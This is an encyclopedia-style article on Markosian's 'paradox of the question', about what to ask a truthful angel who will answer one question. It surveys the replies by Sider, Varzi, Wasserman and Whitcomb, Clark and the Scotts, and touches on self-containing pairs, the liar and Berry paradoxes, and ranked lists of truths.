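# The paradox of the question: what to ask an angel who will answer one question truthfully

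## The angel's offer and whether there is a single best question

The paradox of the question is a puzzle in philosophical logic about how to use a single chance to learn something. An angel who always tells the truth offers to answer one question. The people offered this do not know which question would do them the most good, so they try to learn that from the same answer. They fail, and it is surprisingly hard to say why. The American philosopher Ned Markosian published the puzzle as a three-page story, *The Paradox of the Question* (1997), in the journal *Analysis*. Theodore Sider replied in the same issue, and a small literature on the two papers has followed.

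### The story

An angel appears at a large international conference of philosophers and says he will answer any one question truthfully. The philosophers ask for time to think, and he gives them a day. Colleagues around the world fax and email their suggestions.

Some of them want to ask something practical, such as whether it is better to check a car's oil when the engine is hot or cold. Others object that this would waste a chance to learn something important, and after some discussion most people agree. But nobody knows which important subject to pick. To make the most of the offer, they would already have to know the best question.

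Somebody suggests a question in two parts: what is the best question to ask you, and what is its answer? The group votes this down because it is two questions and the angel promised to answer one. Another proposal is to ask only which question is best and save that question in case a similar chance comes along, but the others think it probably never will. A more popular idea is to ask only for the answer to the best question, without asking what the question is. Support for this grows until people start to worry that the angel might reply "seven" or "yes", which would mean nothing to them without knowing the question.

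With time running out, a young logician proposes a wording that nearly everybody likes. She suggests asking for the ordered pair, meaning two items in a fixed order, written (x, y), whose first member is the best question for them to ask and whose second member is the answer to that question. Because a pair is one thing, this "pair question" looks like a single question, yet the pair would give them both the best question and its answer. The angel returns, hears the question, and replies that the pair they want consists of the question they have just asked and the answer he is now giving, then vanishes. Markosian remarks that they would have done better to ask about the oil, and asks the reader, "What went wrong?"

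The story in Markosian's *The Paradox of the Question* (1996) grew out of a joke that Donald Turner told Markosian. A philosophers' mailing list called ANALYST circulated it as a preprint, under its current title, on 26 May 1996. A blog post, Proper Treatment's *Best question* (2008), reports that the joke is said to be the philosopher Kit Fine's favourite. The logician Raymond Smullyan closed his last book with a version, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Intangible Assets* (2021), in which a man spends fifteen years looking for a great sage and then gets the same reply.

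### What "best" means

Markosian's philosophers never say what would make one question better than another. Sider (1997), in *On the Paradox of the Question*, measures a question's value by how much the human race would benefit from having it answered. On this measure, depth and difficulty don't matter in themselves, so a dull question about how to store grain could easily be more valuable than one about the oldest problem in metaphysics.

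Sider also distinguishes *the* best question, which is better than every other question, from *a* best question, which no other question beats. If two questions tie for doing the most good, both are best questions and neither is the best question. The young logician's wording matters because she asked about *the* best question, which does not exist if there is a tie.

The puzzle does not depend on any rule for counting questions, though a reader might suspect that it does. The philosophers rejected the two-part question because it was two questions, but the pair question asks for exactly the same information, and it is unclear why it should count as only one. One commenter on *The Ultimate Question, and its Answer* (2016), a blog post in which the mathematical physicist John Baez discusses a similar riddle, suggests that the angel gave a useless reply to punish the philosophers for cheating.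 Sider avoids the issue by changing the offer so that the philosophers get fifteen seconds to ask as many questions as they like in English. They can ask either the pair question or the two-part question in that time, and the angel can give the same reply to both.

The new terms also guarantee that there is at least one best question, because human beings can ask only finitely many different questions in fifteen seconds of English, and any finite collection of questions must include at least one that no other beats. Whether there is only one best question remains open.

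### Two proofs about the pair question

Sider begins by calling the angel an imposter, because its reply is false. If the reply were correct, the pair question would be the best question, and the reply would be its answer. But the philosophers can do nothing with the reply, whereas even a true answer about engine oil would have been useful to somebody. So the pair question, with that answer, was not the best one to ask, and the reply cannot be correct.

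The angel in effect claimed both that the pair question is the best question and that his reply is the answer to it. Sider points out that the argument refutes only the second claim. The pair question might still be the best question, with some other answer that a more honest angel would have given.

To close off that possibility Sider needs a separate argument, which has nothing to do with what the angel happened to say. Suppose that the pair question is the best question. Then it must have an answer, since a question without one would be a very poor choice. Call the answer X. The first member of X is the best question, which by supposition is the pair question. The second member is the answer to that question, which is X itself. So:

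X = (pair question, X)

An answer of this form is ungrounded. It consists of the question and itself, so the philosophers can never learn a fact about anything else by studying it. X is useless, so the pair question is not the best question. Sider observes that the philosophers could have worked this out before the angel came back, but he thinks it would be harsh to blame them for failing to find the perfect question in a day.

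Varzi (2001), in *The Best Question*, puts the two results together in the opposite order: the angel's reply is correct only if the pair question is the best question, and it is not, so the reply is false. The formal analysis in Proper Treatment bears this out. There a question is a function that turns a short answer into a full statement. "Who wrote *Emma*?", for instance, turns "Austen" into the statement that Austen wrote *Emma*. The pair question turns a pair (q, a) into the statement that q is the best question and that a correctly answers q. Now put in the pair that the angel offered, and let S stand for the statement that results:

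S = the pair question is the best question, and S

This equation does not determine S, because any statement that implies that the pair question is the best question satisfies it, whether the rest of it is brilliant or absurd. We know for certain only that the angel asserted that the pair question is the best. By Sider's argument that is false, so the angel spoke falsely whatever else S says.

Both of Sider's proofs depend on the value judgement that nobody benefits from the circular reply. Mike Shulman, a mathematician, commented on Baez's post with a story in which somebody does. A philosopher puts the two-part question to a Zen master, hears the same reply, resigns from his university and becomes her disciple. The judgement seems safe unless the reply could enlighten the whole human race in this way, in which case nothing went wrong at the conference.

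### Whether a pair can contain itself

Some readers will object to X before they ask whether it is useful, because they won't see how a pair can be one of its own members.

In ordinary mathematics it cannot. Mathematicians usually build ordered pairs out of sets, and the standard recipe takes (a, b) to be the set {{a}, {a, b}}. Write P for the pair question. If X = (P, X), then X is the set {{P}, {P, X}}. So {P, X} is a member of X, and X is a member of {P, X}. Anyone who goes down from X to a member, and from there to a member of that member, arrives back at X and can go round for ever:

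X ∋ {P, X} ∋ X ∋ {P, X} ∋ …

where "∋" means "has as a member". Standard set theory includes a Foundation Axiom, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-wellfounded Set Theory* explains, rules out every endless descent of this kind. With Foundation in place and pairs built in the usual way, there is no X.

But Foundation is optional, and in 1983 Marco Forti and Furio Honsell studied an axiom that contradicts it. Peter Aczel's 1988 book made that axiom widely known as the Anti-Foundation Axiom. The axiom gives every system of set equations exactly one solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example s = (0, s), whose solution unravels into an endless sequence of zeros. The equation for X has the same form, so X unravels into the pair question repeated without end. It is also possible to keep Foundation and change the definition of a pair, as the computer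 scientist Lawrence Paulson does in *A Concrete Final Coalgebra Theorem for ZF Set Theory*. Paulson's new pair of sets a and b contains every ordinary pair (0, x) with x in a, and every ordinary pair (1, y) with y in b. With these pairs, the equation z = (a, z) again has exactly one solution.

In another comment, Shulman argues that, because the equation has only one solution under the Anti-Foundation Axiom, the angel's description fully identifies the pair. The angel was hiding nothing, because there is nothing more to know about the pair. It also follows that X, the answer Sider derives by supposing that the pair question is the best one, is the pair the angel offered.

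The argument about the pair question does not depend on which set theory we adopt. Suppose the pair question is the best question, so that its answer would be X. If X exists, it is useless, and if X does not exist, the question has no answer. Wasserman and Whitcomb (2011), in *The Paradox of the Question*, which shares its title with Markosian's earlier paper, remark that a question with no answer is no better than a question with a useless one. The pair question is therefore not the best in either case.

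### Why no question beats all the others

Perhaps, then, the best question is some other one, such as Sider's example of how to solve world hunger. The correct answer to the pair question would then contain both the hunger question and the solution, which philosophers could put to use. But then it is hard to see how the hunger question could be better than the pair question, since the answers to both contain the same solution.

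The full argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that one question is better than every other.
2. That question is either the pair question or some other question, Q.
3. If it is the pair question, its answer can only be X = (pair question, X). Since X is useless, or does not exist, the question about car oil is better. This contradicts the supposition.
4. If it is Q, then the answer to the pair question is (Q, Y), where Y is the answer to Q. Whoever asks the pair question gets Y, and learns in addition that Q was the best question. So the pair question is at least as good as Q, and Q is not better than every other question. This contradicts the supposition again.
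5. Therefore no question is better than every other.

One objection to step 4 is that knowing which question was the best may be worth nothing. Wasserman and Whitcomb say in a note that if the philosophers have no interest in the matter, the pair question may be no better than Q. They therefore stipulate that the knowledge does benefit the philosophers. They need the stipulation because they want to show that the pair question would be better than Q, and would therefore be the best question after all. Sider needs only the weaker claim that the pair question is at least as good as Q, since a tie is enough to stop Q from being better than every other question. On his measure, learning that hunger was the right thing to ask about may add little or nothing to the good that a solution would do, but it doesn't reduce that good.

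Wasserman and Whitcomb's stronger version of step 4 lets them state the puzzle as an outright paradox, which they name after Markosian: the pair question is the best question if and only if it is not. Shulman noticed this too. Sider concludes that the pair question is bad and therefore not the best, but that its answer must then be informative, which makes it quite a good question. He also has some sympathy for the angel. If the angel had named some other question and answered it, that reply would also have been false, because giving the philosophers both the question and its answer would have made the pair question better than the one the angel named.

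The paradox can be resolved because several questions may tie for best, so the pair question can fail to be the best without some other question being the best. If there is a tie, the pair question has no answer, just as there is no single tallest person to name in a room where two people of equal height are taller than everyone else. The pair question is then worthless, so it is not even one of the best questions. The reason for calling it the best no longer applies, because that reason depended entirely on the informative answer it would have had if some other question were the single best. Wasserman and Whitcomb say that an honest angel would have corrected the philosophers: "I'm sorry, there is no such ordered pair."

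This solution requires a tie among questions other than the pair question. Suppose that, leaving the pair question aside, the question about hunger were better than all the others. If the pair question had no answer, the question about hunger would be better than that too, and would be the single best question. But then the pair question would have an answer, and the contradiction would return.

Ties are easy to find. "How can we end world hunger?" and "What is the answer to the question of how we can end world hunger?" have the same answer and would do the same amount of good. Sider gives the philosophers fifteen seconds to speak in English, so these count as two different things to say, and almost any question worth asking can be reworded in this way. But suppose both wordings express one question. If the number of questions is still finite, the five steps would then show that two questions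 with different contents must do humanity exactly equal amounts of good, or at least that neither is better than the other. It would be strange to learn this by reasoning alone.

On this account, the philosophers were at fault for asking for something that does not exist, and the angel was at fault for pretending to give it to them. The pair question also assumes that the best question has only one correct answer, which Wasserman and Whitcomb doubt too. Sider takes the natural next step of dropping both assumptions and asking for one of the best questions together with one of its answers, which leads him to a paradox he does not know how to solve.

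## When several questions tie for best

Sider's replacement for the pair question asks for an ordered pair made up of one of the best questions and one of its answers. This "one-of-the-best question" makes sense even if several questions tie for best and each has several correct answers. It then has many correct answers, and the angel may give any of them. Sider finds that it leads to a contradiction, which he calls the real paradox of the question, although it at first looks like a good thing to ask because some of its answers should be useful.

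### Sider's paradox

The one-of-the-best question either is or is not one of the best questions. Suppose that it is.

1. It cannot be the only best question. If it were, its only answer would be X = (one-of-the-best question, X), which is ungrounded and useless in the same way as the answer to the pair question.
2. So it ties with other questions. Some of these must be first-order questions, meaning questions about the world, such as how to end world hunger. If all the best questions were questions about questions, all their answers would be useless.
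3. The angel might therefore reply with the hunger question and its solution. But the one-of-the-best question is also among the best, so X seems to be a correct answer too, and the angel might give that instead.
4. People who ask directly about hunger do not run this risk. The hunger question is therefore better, and the one-of-the-best question is not one of the best after all.

Now suppose that it is not one of the best.

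1. Then no correct answer can have it as the first member, so the angel cannot truthfully reply with X.
2. Every correct answer now consists of some other question that is one of the best, together with an answer to it. Whoever asks will learn how to end world hunger, or something just as valuable.
3. It is hard to see how this could be worse than asking about hunger directly. But a question as good as one of the best questions is itself one of the best.

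Both suppositions lead to a contradiction. Wasserman and Whitcomb call this Sider's Paradox. Sider says that denying that angels exist does not help, because we only have to consider how much good it would do to have each question answered. Avoiding the question does not help either, since the contradiction arises as soon as there is such a question to rank.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much the argument depends on what the answers are worth. Let each of the best first-order questions be worth 100, and let X be worth 0. Let p be the chance that the angel gives X if it is a correct answer. Let e be the extra benefit of learning that a question is one of the best. If we take the value of a risky question to be its average value over the possible replies, the one-of-the-best question is worth:

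- (1 − p)(100 + e) if it counts as one of the best
- 100 + e if it does not

Suppose e is 0 or more. If the question is not one of the best, it is worth at least 100, which makes it at least as good as the best first-order questions, so it must be one of the best. In that case, its value must be exactly 100. If its value were lower, the hunger question would beat it. If its value were higher, it would be the only best question, so its only possible answer would be X and it would be worth nothing.

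| e | p | Value if it counts as one of the best | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 90 | Contradiction: the hunger question is better |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | Consistent: the two questions tie |
| 1 | 0 | 101 | Contradiction: it becomes the only best question, with a useless answer |
| 1 | 1/101 | 100 | Consistent: the two questions tie |
| 1 | 0.1 | 90.9 | Contradiction: the hunger question is better |

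The two questions tie only when p = e/(100 + e). Any p above 0 therefore gives a contradiction when e = 0, as does any p other than 1/101 when e = 1. An angel who chose at random among 101 correct answers, exactly one of them circular, would meet this condition when e = 1, but only by coincidence.

Sider's own argument concerns the danger of getting X, which causes the trouble when e = 0. When e is above 0, there is a second way to reach a contradiction, because the one-of-the-best question may be better than the questions it asks about, and so not tie with them. e could also be below 0, perhaps because the longer answer takes a little more of everybody's time. There is no paradox in that case, because the one-of-the-best question is slightly worse than the hunger question and so isn't one of the best.

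### Whether the angel could give the circular answer

If e = 0, the paradox depends on whether X is really among the answers the angel could give. Standard set theory rules X out. That did not rescue the pair question, which had no other possible answer, but the one-of-the-best question does have others. Write B for the one-of-the-best question, H for the hunger question and Y for its solution. If B and H tie for best, the correct answers include:

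(H, Y), (B, (H, Y)), (B, (B, (H, Y))), …

Pairs further along the list take longer to unpack, but every pair contains the solution to world hunger. Standard set theory also guarantees that the unpacking always ends, and it can end only at a first-order question with its answer. So every correct answer is useful and p is 0. If e is also 0, B ties with H and there is no contradiction.

The danger might return if we think of answers as utterances. The angel can always say "the question you have just asked, and this answer". The second member of that pair is an utterance, which refers to the pair without containing it, and set theory doesn't rule out utterances that refer to themselves.

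But the angel has promised to tell the truth, so the reply also has to be correct. It is correct if B is one of the best questions and the reply is a correct answer to B. Suppose B is one of the best. Then the reply is correct if and only if it is correct, which doesn't determine whether it is correct. The sentence "This sentence is true" has the same problem. Clark (2012), in *Paradoxes from A to Z*, compares that sentence to an idle cog because nothing could make it true or false.

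The same holds for X in a set theory that allows it to exist. Sider assumes that X would be a correct answer if B were one of the best questions, but the meaning of B doesn't require this. With the pair question, supposing that it was the best question meant that it had an answer, and X was the only candidate. Here we can say that X is incorrect and still have plenty of correct answers.

There is also a principled reason to rule out the circular reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) describes a view on which whether a sentence is true must ultimately depend on sentences that do not mention truth. "It is true that Sarah is home" meets this requirement because it depends only on whether Sarah is home. The circular reply never leads back to such a sentence. If correct answers must meet the same requirement, a truthful angel cannot give the circular reply, and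 p is 0 whether answers are sets or utterances.

This is the simplest answer to Sider's argument as he states it, but it works only if e = 0. If e = 1, ruling out the circular reply makes B worth 101. B is then the only best question, so it has no useful answer.

### Whether there are any best questions

Both halves of Sider's argument assume that some questions are best. In the first of their two solutions, Wasserman and Whitcomb deny this and suggest that for every question there may be a better one. Sider had considered the idea but found it hard to believe that reasoning alone could force us to accept it. Wasserman and Whitcomb find his objection puzzling, because he had just used reasoning alone to show that no single question is best. They say the two arguments have the same form, since in each we reject an assumption to escape a paradox.

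The arguments have the same form, but it is easier to accept that there is no single best question than that there are no best questions at all. Rewording a question is enough to produce a tie, whereas having no best questions would require an endless supply of better and better ones.

Sider has a second objection, which Wasserman and Whitcomb do not answer. His fifteen-second limit leaves only finitely many questions. Anyone who keeps moving from one question to a better one can never return to an earlier question, and so must stop at one that no other beats. This holds even if some questions cannot be compared, as Varzi allows for true propositions, because a best question only has to be unbeaten.

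Wasserman and Whitcomb give a separate argument that there is no best question: there is an endless series of questions, each better than the one before. But only finitely many of them could be asked in the fifteen seconds that Sider's version allows. Their first solution may therefore work for Markosian's original offer, which has no time limit, but it does not resolve the paradox in Sider's version.

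### Whether other questions are just as risky

In their second solution, they accept that there are best questions but deny that the one-of-the-best question is especially risky. An angel could truthfully answer the hunger question by saying that the solution to world hunger is the solution to world hunger. They argue that if every question risks a useless answer like this, the risk is no reason to rank the one-of-the-best question below the others. Sider mentions this useless reply in a footnote but does not apply it to his paradox.

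Every question carries some risk of a useless reply, but whether the risks are equal depends on how the angel chooses a reply. If the angel is unhelpful one day in ten, and on those days gives a useless reply to any question, the risks are equal, because every question has at least one useless reply. If the angel instead picks at random from all the true replies, the risks may differ, because the one-of-the-best question may have an extra useless reply, X, besides the empty rewordings it shares with the hunger question. The risks also differ if the angel always names things as plainly as possible, because this rules out the empty replies about hunger but not X, which cannot be named more plainly.

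Even with equal risks, the solution fails if e is above 0. Suppose each question has a one-in-ten chance of a useless reply and e = 1. The hunger question is then worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the one-of-the-best question is worth 0.9 × 101 = 90.9. That makes the second question the only best one, so it loses its useful answers. Wasserman and Whitcomb stipulated that e is above 0 when they discussed the pair question. On Sider's Paradox, they say only that the one-of-the-best question would be "just as good" as a first-order question, which fits e = 0. If the stipulation still holds, their second solution works only if some extra risk happens to cancel the extra benefit exactly.

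### The liar and Clark's tokens

Sider does not know whether his paradox is a variant of one of the familiar semantic paradoxes, which involve notions such as truth and reference. Varzi says it is similar to them. The best known is the liar paradox, one version of which is the sentence "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, then it isn't true, and if it isn't true, then it is.

Sider's paradox has the same structure, but it also depends on facts about benefit and risk, since some values of e and p produce no contradiction. Some versions of the liar depend on facts too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Charles Parsons, in which somebody in room 101 writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" on the blackboard without realising which room they are in. The sentence would not be paradoxical in any other room.

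Clark brings the puzzle closer to the liar paradox by looking at a single reply. His question asks for an example of one of the best questions together with its answer, and the reply is "that question and this answer". If the reply is correct, it is useless, so the question is not one of the best and the reply is incorrect. If the reply is incorrect, Clark argues, all the correct answers are very useful. The question is then one of the best, so the reply is correct.

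The last step has a gap. The reply implies both that the question is one of the best and that the reply is a correct answer to it. If the reply is incorrect, the first claim may well be true, but the second is false, so the reply remains incorrect. We can therefore call it incorrect without contradiction, unless Clark's question requires only a good question, whether or not the answer given with it is correct.

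Clark reaches the same verdict by distinguishing tokens from types. A token is a particular utterance or inscription, and a type is the string of words that many tokens share. Gaifman's *Pointers to Truth* (1992) uses this distinction to treat the liar paradox. Suppose the sentence on line 1 of a page is "The sentence on line 1 is not true." If we conclude that it is not true, we can report this by writing the same words on line 2, and this second token expresses something quite different from the first. Gaifman thinks that words such as "know" and "believe" need the same treatment, so it is reasonable to try it on "best" too.

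Clark holds that a token of the question is one of the best only if it gets a valuable answer. The reply "that question and this answer" is not valuable, so a token that gets it is not one of the best, and the reply is false. Another token of the same words could be one of the best if it got, say, the solution to world poverty. Clark expects some readers to call this a cheat, because the paradox seemed to be about types. He replies that a type would be one of the best only if its tokens got informative answers. A token that gets the circular reply shows that not all of them do, so the reply is false on that reading too.

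Sider, however, ranks the questions before anyone asks them, when there are no replies by which to judge a token. Clark's account can still help, because if the circular reply would always be false, a truthful angel would never give it, and anyone comparing the questions in advance can set p to 0. This removes the contradiction when e = 0. But suppose e = 1 and a token of the one-of-the-best question is answered with the hunger question and its solution. That token is worth 101, more than any token of the hunger question. The hunger question is then not one of the best, so the angel's answer was wrong, and distinguishing tokens from types doesn't solve this problem.

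Clark's treatment probably dates from 1999. In his book's acknowledgements, he says that the book reuses material from the appendix to "Recalcitrant variants of the liar paradox", a paper he published in *Analysis* that year, and PhilArchive lists the same paper as citing Markosian's story. The general approach is controversial. Weir (2000) criticised it in "Token relativism and the Liar", and Goldstein (2001) defended it against Weir in "Truth-Bearers and the Liar".

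The claim that a liar token expresses no statement faces a well-known difficulty. If "This sentence does not express a true statement" expresses no statement, then it does not express a true one, which is what it seems to say. Clark answers that only a different token can say this. He doesn't need that answer for the paradox of the question, because he takes the circular reply to be false rather than meaningless, and the reply doesn't say that it is false.

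### Which questions "best" covers

In another comment on Baez's post, Shulman said that Markosian's story reminded him of Berry's paradox, which Bertrand Russell reported in 1906. The phrase "the least integer not describable in fewer than twenty syllables" has only nineteen syllables, so it seems to describe a number that cannot be described in fewer than twenty. Shulman suggested that "best" causes trouble in the same way as "describable", because each word covers a collection that nobody has clearly specified, and the paradox arises when that collection includes the phrase containing the word.

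Clark discusses a remedy for Berry's paradox that sorts descriptions into levels. Descriptions at the bottom level do not mention describability, and those at the next level can refer only to descriptions at the bottom. Berry's phrase then picks out the least integer that no bottom-level description of fewer than twenty syllables describes. The phrase is not itself at the bottom level, so there is no contradiction. Clark says this looks ad hoc on the face of it.

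Under this remedy, the philosophers would ask the angel for one of the best first-order questions and one of its answers. This new question is not itself first-order, so X is not a possible answer. If e is above 0, the new question is better than every first-order question, but that is not a problem, because the hunger question can still be one of the best first-order questions. The philosophers would get the solution they wanted and learn that they had been right to want it. But when e is above 0, Sider's original question still leads to a contradiction unless unrestricted "best" has no definite meaning.

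## Asking for the most useful truths

Both paradoxes come from ranking questions, because the value of a question about questions depends on its own place in the ranking. Sider's practical advice is to rank true propositions instead. A proposition is what a sentence states, such as that snow is white. At the conference, he would have suggested asking for the true proposition that people would benefit most from being told, or for one of them if several tie.

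### One truth

Sider points out that this wording rules out a bare reply such as "seven", which had worried Markosian's philosophers. A proposition would do people little good if they couldn't tell what it was about, so it would not be among the most beneficial.

The angel can no longer reply with the circular pair either, because the philosophers have asked for a proposition. Nor can a truthful angel reply with a circular proposition, P, which states only that P is the most beneficial truth to be told, because P is useless and therefore false. Ruling out the circular reply to the one-of-the-best question made that question better, which made the reply possible again. Ruling out P doesn't make P a possible reply again, because P is still useless and the ranking doesn't depend on how good the philosophers' question is.

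Another difficulty is that Sider's question may have no answer. His fifteen-second limit applies to questions, not answers, so the angel may have infinitely many propositions to choose from. If one truth describes how to end hunger and another how to cure malaria, joining them with "and" makes a third truth, which should do more good than either. If adding another useful truth always helped, no proposition would be the most beneficial. Adding truths probably stops helping at some point, since people can listen for only so long, but the best proposition could still be enormously long.

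### Every answer at once

The Oxford mathematician Alexander Scott and Michael Scott made a more ambitious proposal in their 1999 *Analysis* paper, also called *The Paradox of the Question*. According to Wasserman and Whitcomb, the Scotts give every question in English a code number and ask for the sequence of all the answers, in code order. The angel is to say "rhubarb" for any number that does not belong to an answerable question.

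One way to number the questions is to list every string of letters and spaces, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. "How can we end world hunger" has 27 characters, and more than 10³⁸ strings come before it. The angel would answer "rhubarb" to nearly all of them. Even at a billion entries a second, the angel would need more than 300 billion times the age of the universe to reach the answer about hunger. The philosophers could give useful questions low numbers, but to do this well they would need to know which questions are useful, which is the problem they started with.

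Wasserman and Whitcomb attribute the objection about order to Varzi. But the passage they quote is about asking for all true propositions, and Varzi's reference list does not include the Scotts.

The Scotts' question's own place in the sequence also causes a problem. The question is in English, so it has a code number, k.

- Suppose it is answerable. Its answer is the whole sequence, so the kth member of the sequence is the sequence itself. Standard set theory rules this out, just as it rules out a pair that contains itself.
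- Suppose it is not answerable. Then the kth member is "rhubarb", and the other members are whatever they would have been anyway. This seems to be a perfectly definite sequence, so the question has an answer after all.

One way to avoid this problem is to adopt the Anti-Foundation Axiom, which allows the sequence to contain itself. The sequence would still be useful, unlike the angel's circular pair, because it would also contain the answers to all the ordinary questions.

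But changing the set theory does not help with every question. For example, no member of the Scotts' sequence can be right for the question "Is 'no' the member of the Scotts' sequence at this question's own number?" If the member is "yes", the correct answer is "no". If it is "no", the correct answer is "yes". If it is "rhubarb", it is not "no", so the correct answer is "no", which means the question was answerable and "rhubarb" is wrong too.

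Richard's paradox, which Jules Richard published in 1905, is closely related. Suppose we list all the real numbers that can be defined in finitely many words. We can then define a new number whose first digit differs from that of the first number, whose second digit differs from that of the second, and so on. We have defined it in finitely many words, yet it differs from every number on the list. Clark explains that Henri Poincaré's remedy was to forbid defining a collection in terms of itself. Kurt Gödel objected that classical mathematics contains real numbers that can be defined only in terms of all the real numbers.

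The Scotts could avoid the problem without taking sides on this by numbering only questions that do not mention the sequence, which would not exclude anything the philosophers wanted to know.

### A finite list

Varzi improves Sider's question in stages. He first asks for *all* the true propositions that would be most beneficial to be told, since the angel has limited the number of questions but not the length of the answer. If several propositions tie, the philosophers will hear them all.

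This still leaves out truths that are not among the most useful, such as who Shakespeare was or the best way to change a car's oil. But if asked for all truths, of which there are infinitely many, the angel might begin with an endless run of silly ones. Varzi therefore asks for all the true propositions that can be stated in at most n words from a fixed, finite vocabulary, V. A word limit alone would not make the list finite, because English has infinitely many numerals and names, and so infinitely many short sentences. V can still be very large, and he suggests including every English word that has ever appeared in print.

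The limit makes the answer finite. It also solves the problem of joining truths with "and", because among finitely many truths, as among finitely many questions, there must be at least one such that none of the others is better.

A finite list can still be far too long to use. Suppose V contains 10,000 words and n is 20. There are then 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of exactly twenty words. Most of these are nonsense and many of the rest are false, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰ stated a truth, there would be 10⁴⁰ truths. Someone who heard one truth every eight seconds, eight hours a day for eighty years, would hear about 100 million.

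Varzi wants the question to benefit later generations too, and proposes recording everything the angel says. But even if people listened day and night for a billion years, they would hear fewer than one in 10²⁴ of the truths. Nearly all the practical value of the list therefore depends on which truths the angel states first.

### Putting the most useful truths first

Varzi's reason for ordering the list is that some truths are urgent. There might be one that we have to learn within a year to avoid accidentally blowing up the planet. He defines a relation R that puts one truth before another if it is more beneficial to know the first before the second. R may be unable to compare some truths, so he adds two tie-breaks. In the full ordering, p comes before q if:

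1. R puts p before q; or
2. R cannot compare them, and p is shorter; or
3. R cannot compare them, they are equally long, and p comes first alphabetically.

He then asks for the same truths as before, but in this order. If a diet of pasta puttanesca and kumquats would lengthen our lives, the angel will mention it early, and we will live to hear more of the list. Logical truths such as "snow is white or it is not" are not useful, so they will come near the end.

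These rules may not put all the truths in a single line, although Varzi says they do. Suppose there is a fifteen-word truth about a treatment for some disease, a five-word truth about a slightly worse treatment for it, and a ten-word truth about Shakespeare that R cannot compare with either. The better treatment comes before the worse one because it is more beneficial. The worse treatment comes before Shakespeare, and Shakespeare before the better treatment, because the shorter truth goes first in each case. The order is therefore circular, and none of the three truths is first.

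A simple repair is to have the angel, at each step, set aside any untold truth that R puts after another untold truth, then pick the shortest of the rest, breaking ties alphabetically. This always works on a finite list. In the example, the resulting order is Shakespeare, then the better treatment, then the worse one.

With the order fixed, the philosophers can use a much larger n. They will need to, since a plan to end world hunger is unlikely to fit into twenty words. If n were 10,000, there would be 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, but the useless ones would only lengthen the end of the list.

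Wasserman and Whitcomb simplify the question by asking for all true propositions in order of benefit, with no word limit, and call the result "fantastic". But without a limit, every truth might be less beneficial than some longer one, and then the angel would have no first truth to state.

### Removing repetition

The angel might still repeat the same truth in different forms. Anyone who knows that snow is white learns nothing from hearing that either snow is white or grass is both green and not green. Varzi therefore asks for only the first member of each group of logically equivalent propositions. He chooses a logical theory in which a mechanical procedure can always settle whether two propositions are equivalent, so the philosophers could work out the omitted versions themselves.

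This does not remove enough. Suppose that the most useful truth, A, takes ten words and that n is 20. "A, and snow is white" stays on the list because it adds information and so is not equivalent to A. It is also more beneficial than any truth much less useful than A. The angel would therefore repeat A with every true addition of up to nine words before giving, say, a twelve-word truth only half as useful. There are 10³⁶ strings of nine words. If only one in 10²⁰ of them states a truth, the angel will repeat A 10¹⁶ times, which would take over 300 million years at one repetition a second.

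Varzi considers asking for something like a set of axioms, from which all the other relevant truths would follow. He doubts that such improvements are very important, but the repetition of A suggests that they are. A simpler remedy would be to rank each truth by how much it adds to the truths already given. "A, and snow is white" would fall far down the list once the angel had given A. Logically equivalent versions would fall too, so there would be less need to remove them separately.

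### Matching answers to questions

A long series of truths is also hard to search. Someone wondering whether to check the oil when the engine is hot or cold would have to find one minor truth among all the others. Varzi's last major change is to ask for pairs of questions and correct answers, with at most n words from V in each. He ranks the questions by benefit, ranks the answers to each question in the same way, and removes logical equivalents from both.

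The pairs come in the order of their questions, and pairs with the same question come in the order of their answers. Varzi considers allowing only one answer to each question, which would make the order simpler, but some questions, such as "What is a good restaurant in Rome?", have several good answers. If the list includes them all, the angel must give every answer to the top question before giving any answer to the next, a problem Varzi does not mention. If the top question is how to reduce hunger, it could have billions of correct answers. The angel could avoid this by giving the best answer to every question first, then the second-best answers.

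The word limit prevents the self-reference that caused problems for the Scotts' question. Each answer on Varzi's list can have at most n words, but the full answer to his question is the whole list, which has far more than n. So the list cannot contain his question paired with its full answer, however large n is. It also excludes the pair question with the angel's circular reply, because that reply is false. Some foolish pairs will remain, such as "What is your answer to this question?" with "This is the answer to your question", but they will do no harm because they will come near the end.

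However, the limit allows short sentences about the list, such as the eight-word sentence "The angel's list does not contain this sentence." If an answer on the list states it, it is false and should not be there. If no answer states it, it is true and short enough, so it should be there, at least as an answer to the question of whether it is true.

Pairing also means that the angel has to rank questions again, which Sider's proposal avoided. Sider's wording of the one-of-the-best question has twenty words, so it qualifies when n is 20, and his paradox may leave the angel with no consistent value to rank it by. The philosophers can solve both problems by leaving "list", "question" and any other words that would let a sentence refer to the list or the ranking out of V. The same kind of restriction would rescue the Scotts' question.

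Varzi's final list would still be hard to request in the fifteen seconds that Sider's version of the offer allows. The question has nearly seventy words, counting each symbol as one, and takes almost half a minute to say at an ordinary pace, even without an explanation of the symbols. The version that asks only for truths in order of benefit has about twenty words and would fit in the time, provided that the angel already knew what n, V and the ordering were.

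## True answers that tell the questioner nothing

The angel in Markosian's story promises a truthful answer but not a useful one, so he might waste the philosophers' question however well they word it. Sider's request for the most beneficial truth and Varzi's ranked lists ensure that the philosophers ask for something worth having, but the angel can still refer to it in a way that tells them nothing.

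### Useful things under useless names

Wasserman and Whitcomb use the question "Who is the author of *Huckleberry Finn*?" to show how easily the angel can give a true answer that tells the questioner nothing. The angel could say "Mark Twain" or "Samuel Clemens". If Twain is his favourite author, he could also say "My favourite author". He could make up a name for Twain and reply "Al". Or he could say "The author of *Huckleberry Finn*".

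The angel can use the same tricks when asked for every truth in order of benefit. He can reply that the answer is the sequence he is thinking of right now, or name the sequence "Bill" and say "Bill". Asking for a *helpful* reply doesn't prevent this, because he can pick out a helpful reply, name it "Claire", and say "Claire".

Baez imagines a crueller response to Sider's question, in which the angel says that the most beneficial truth is the one everybody will learn on 12 November 2020, "two days after it is too late". Baez was writing in September 2016, so people who believed the angel would still have had four years' warning that something was going to happen, without knowing what.

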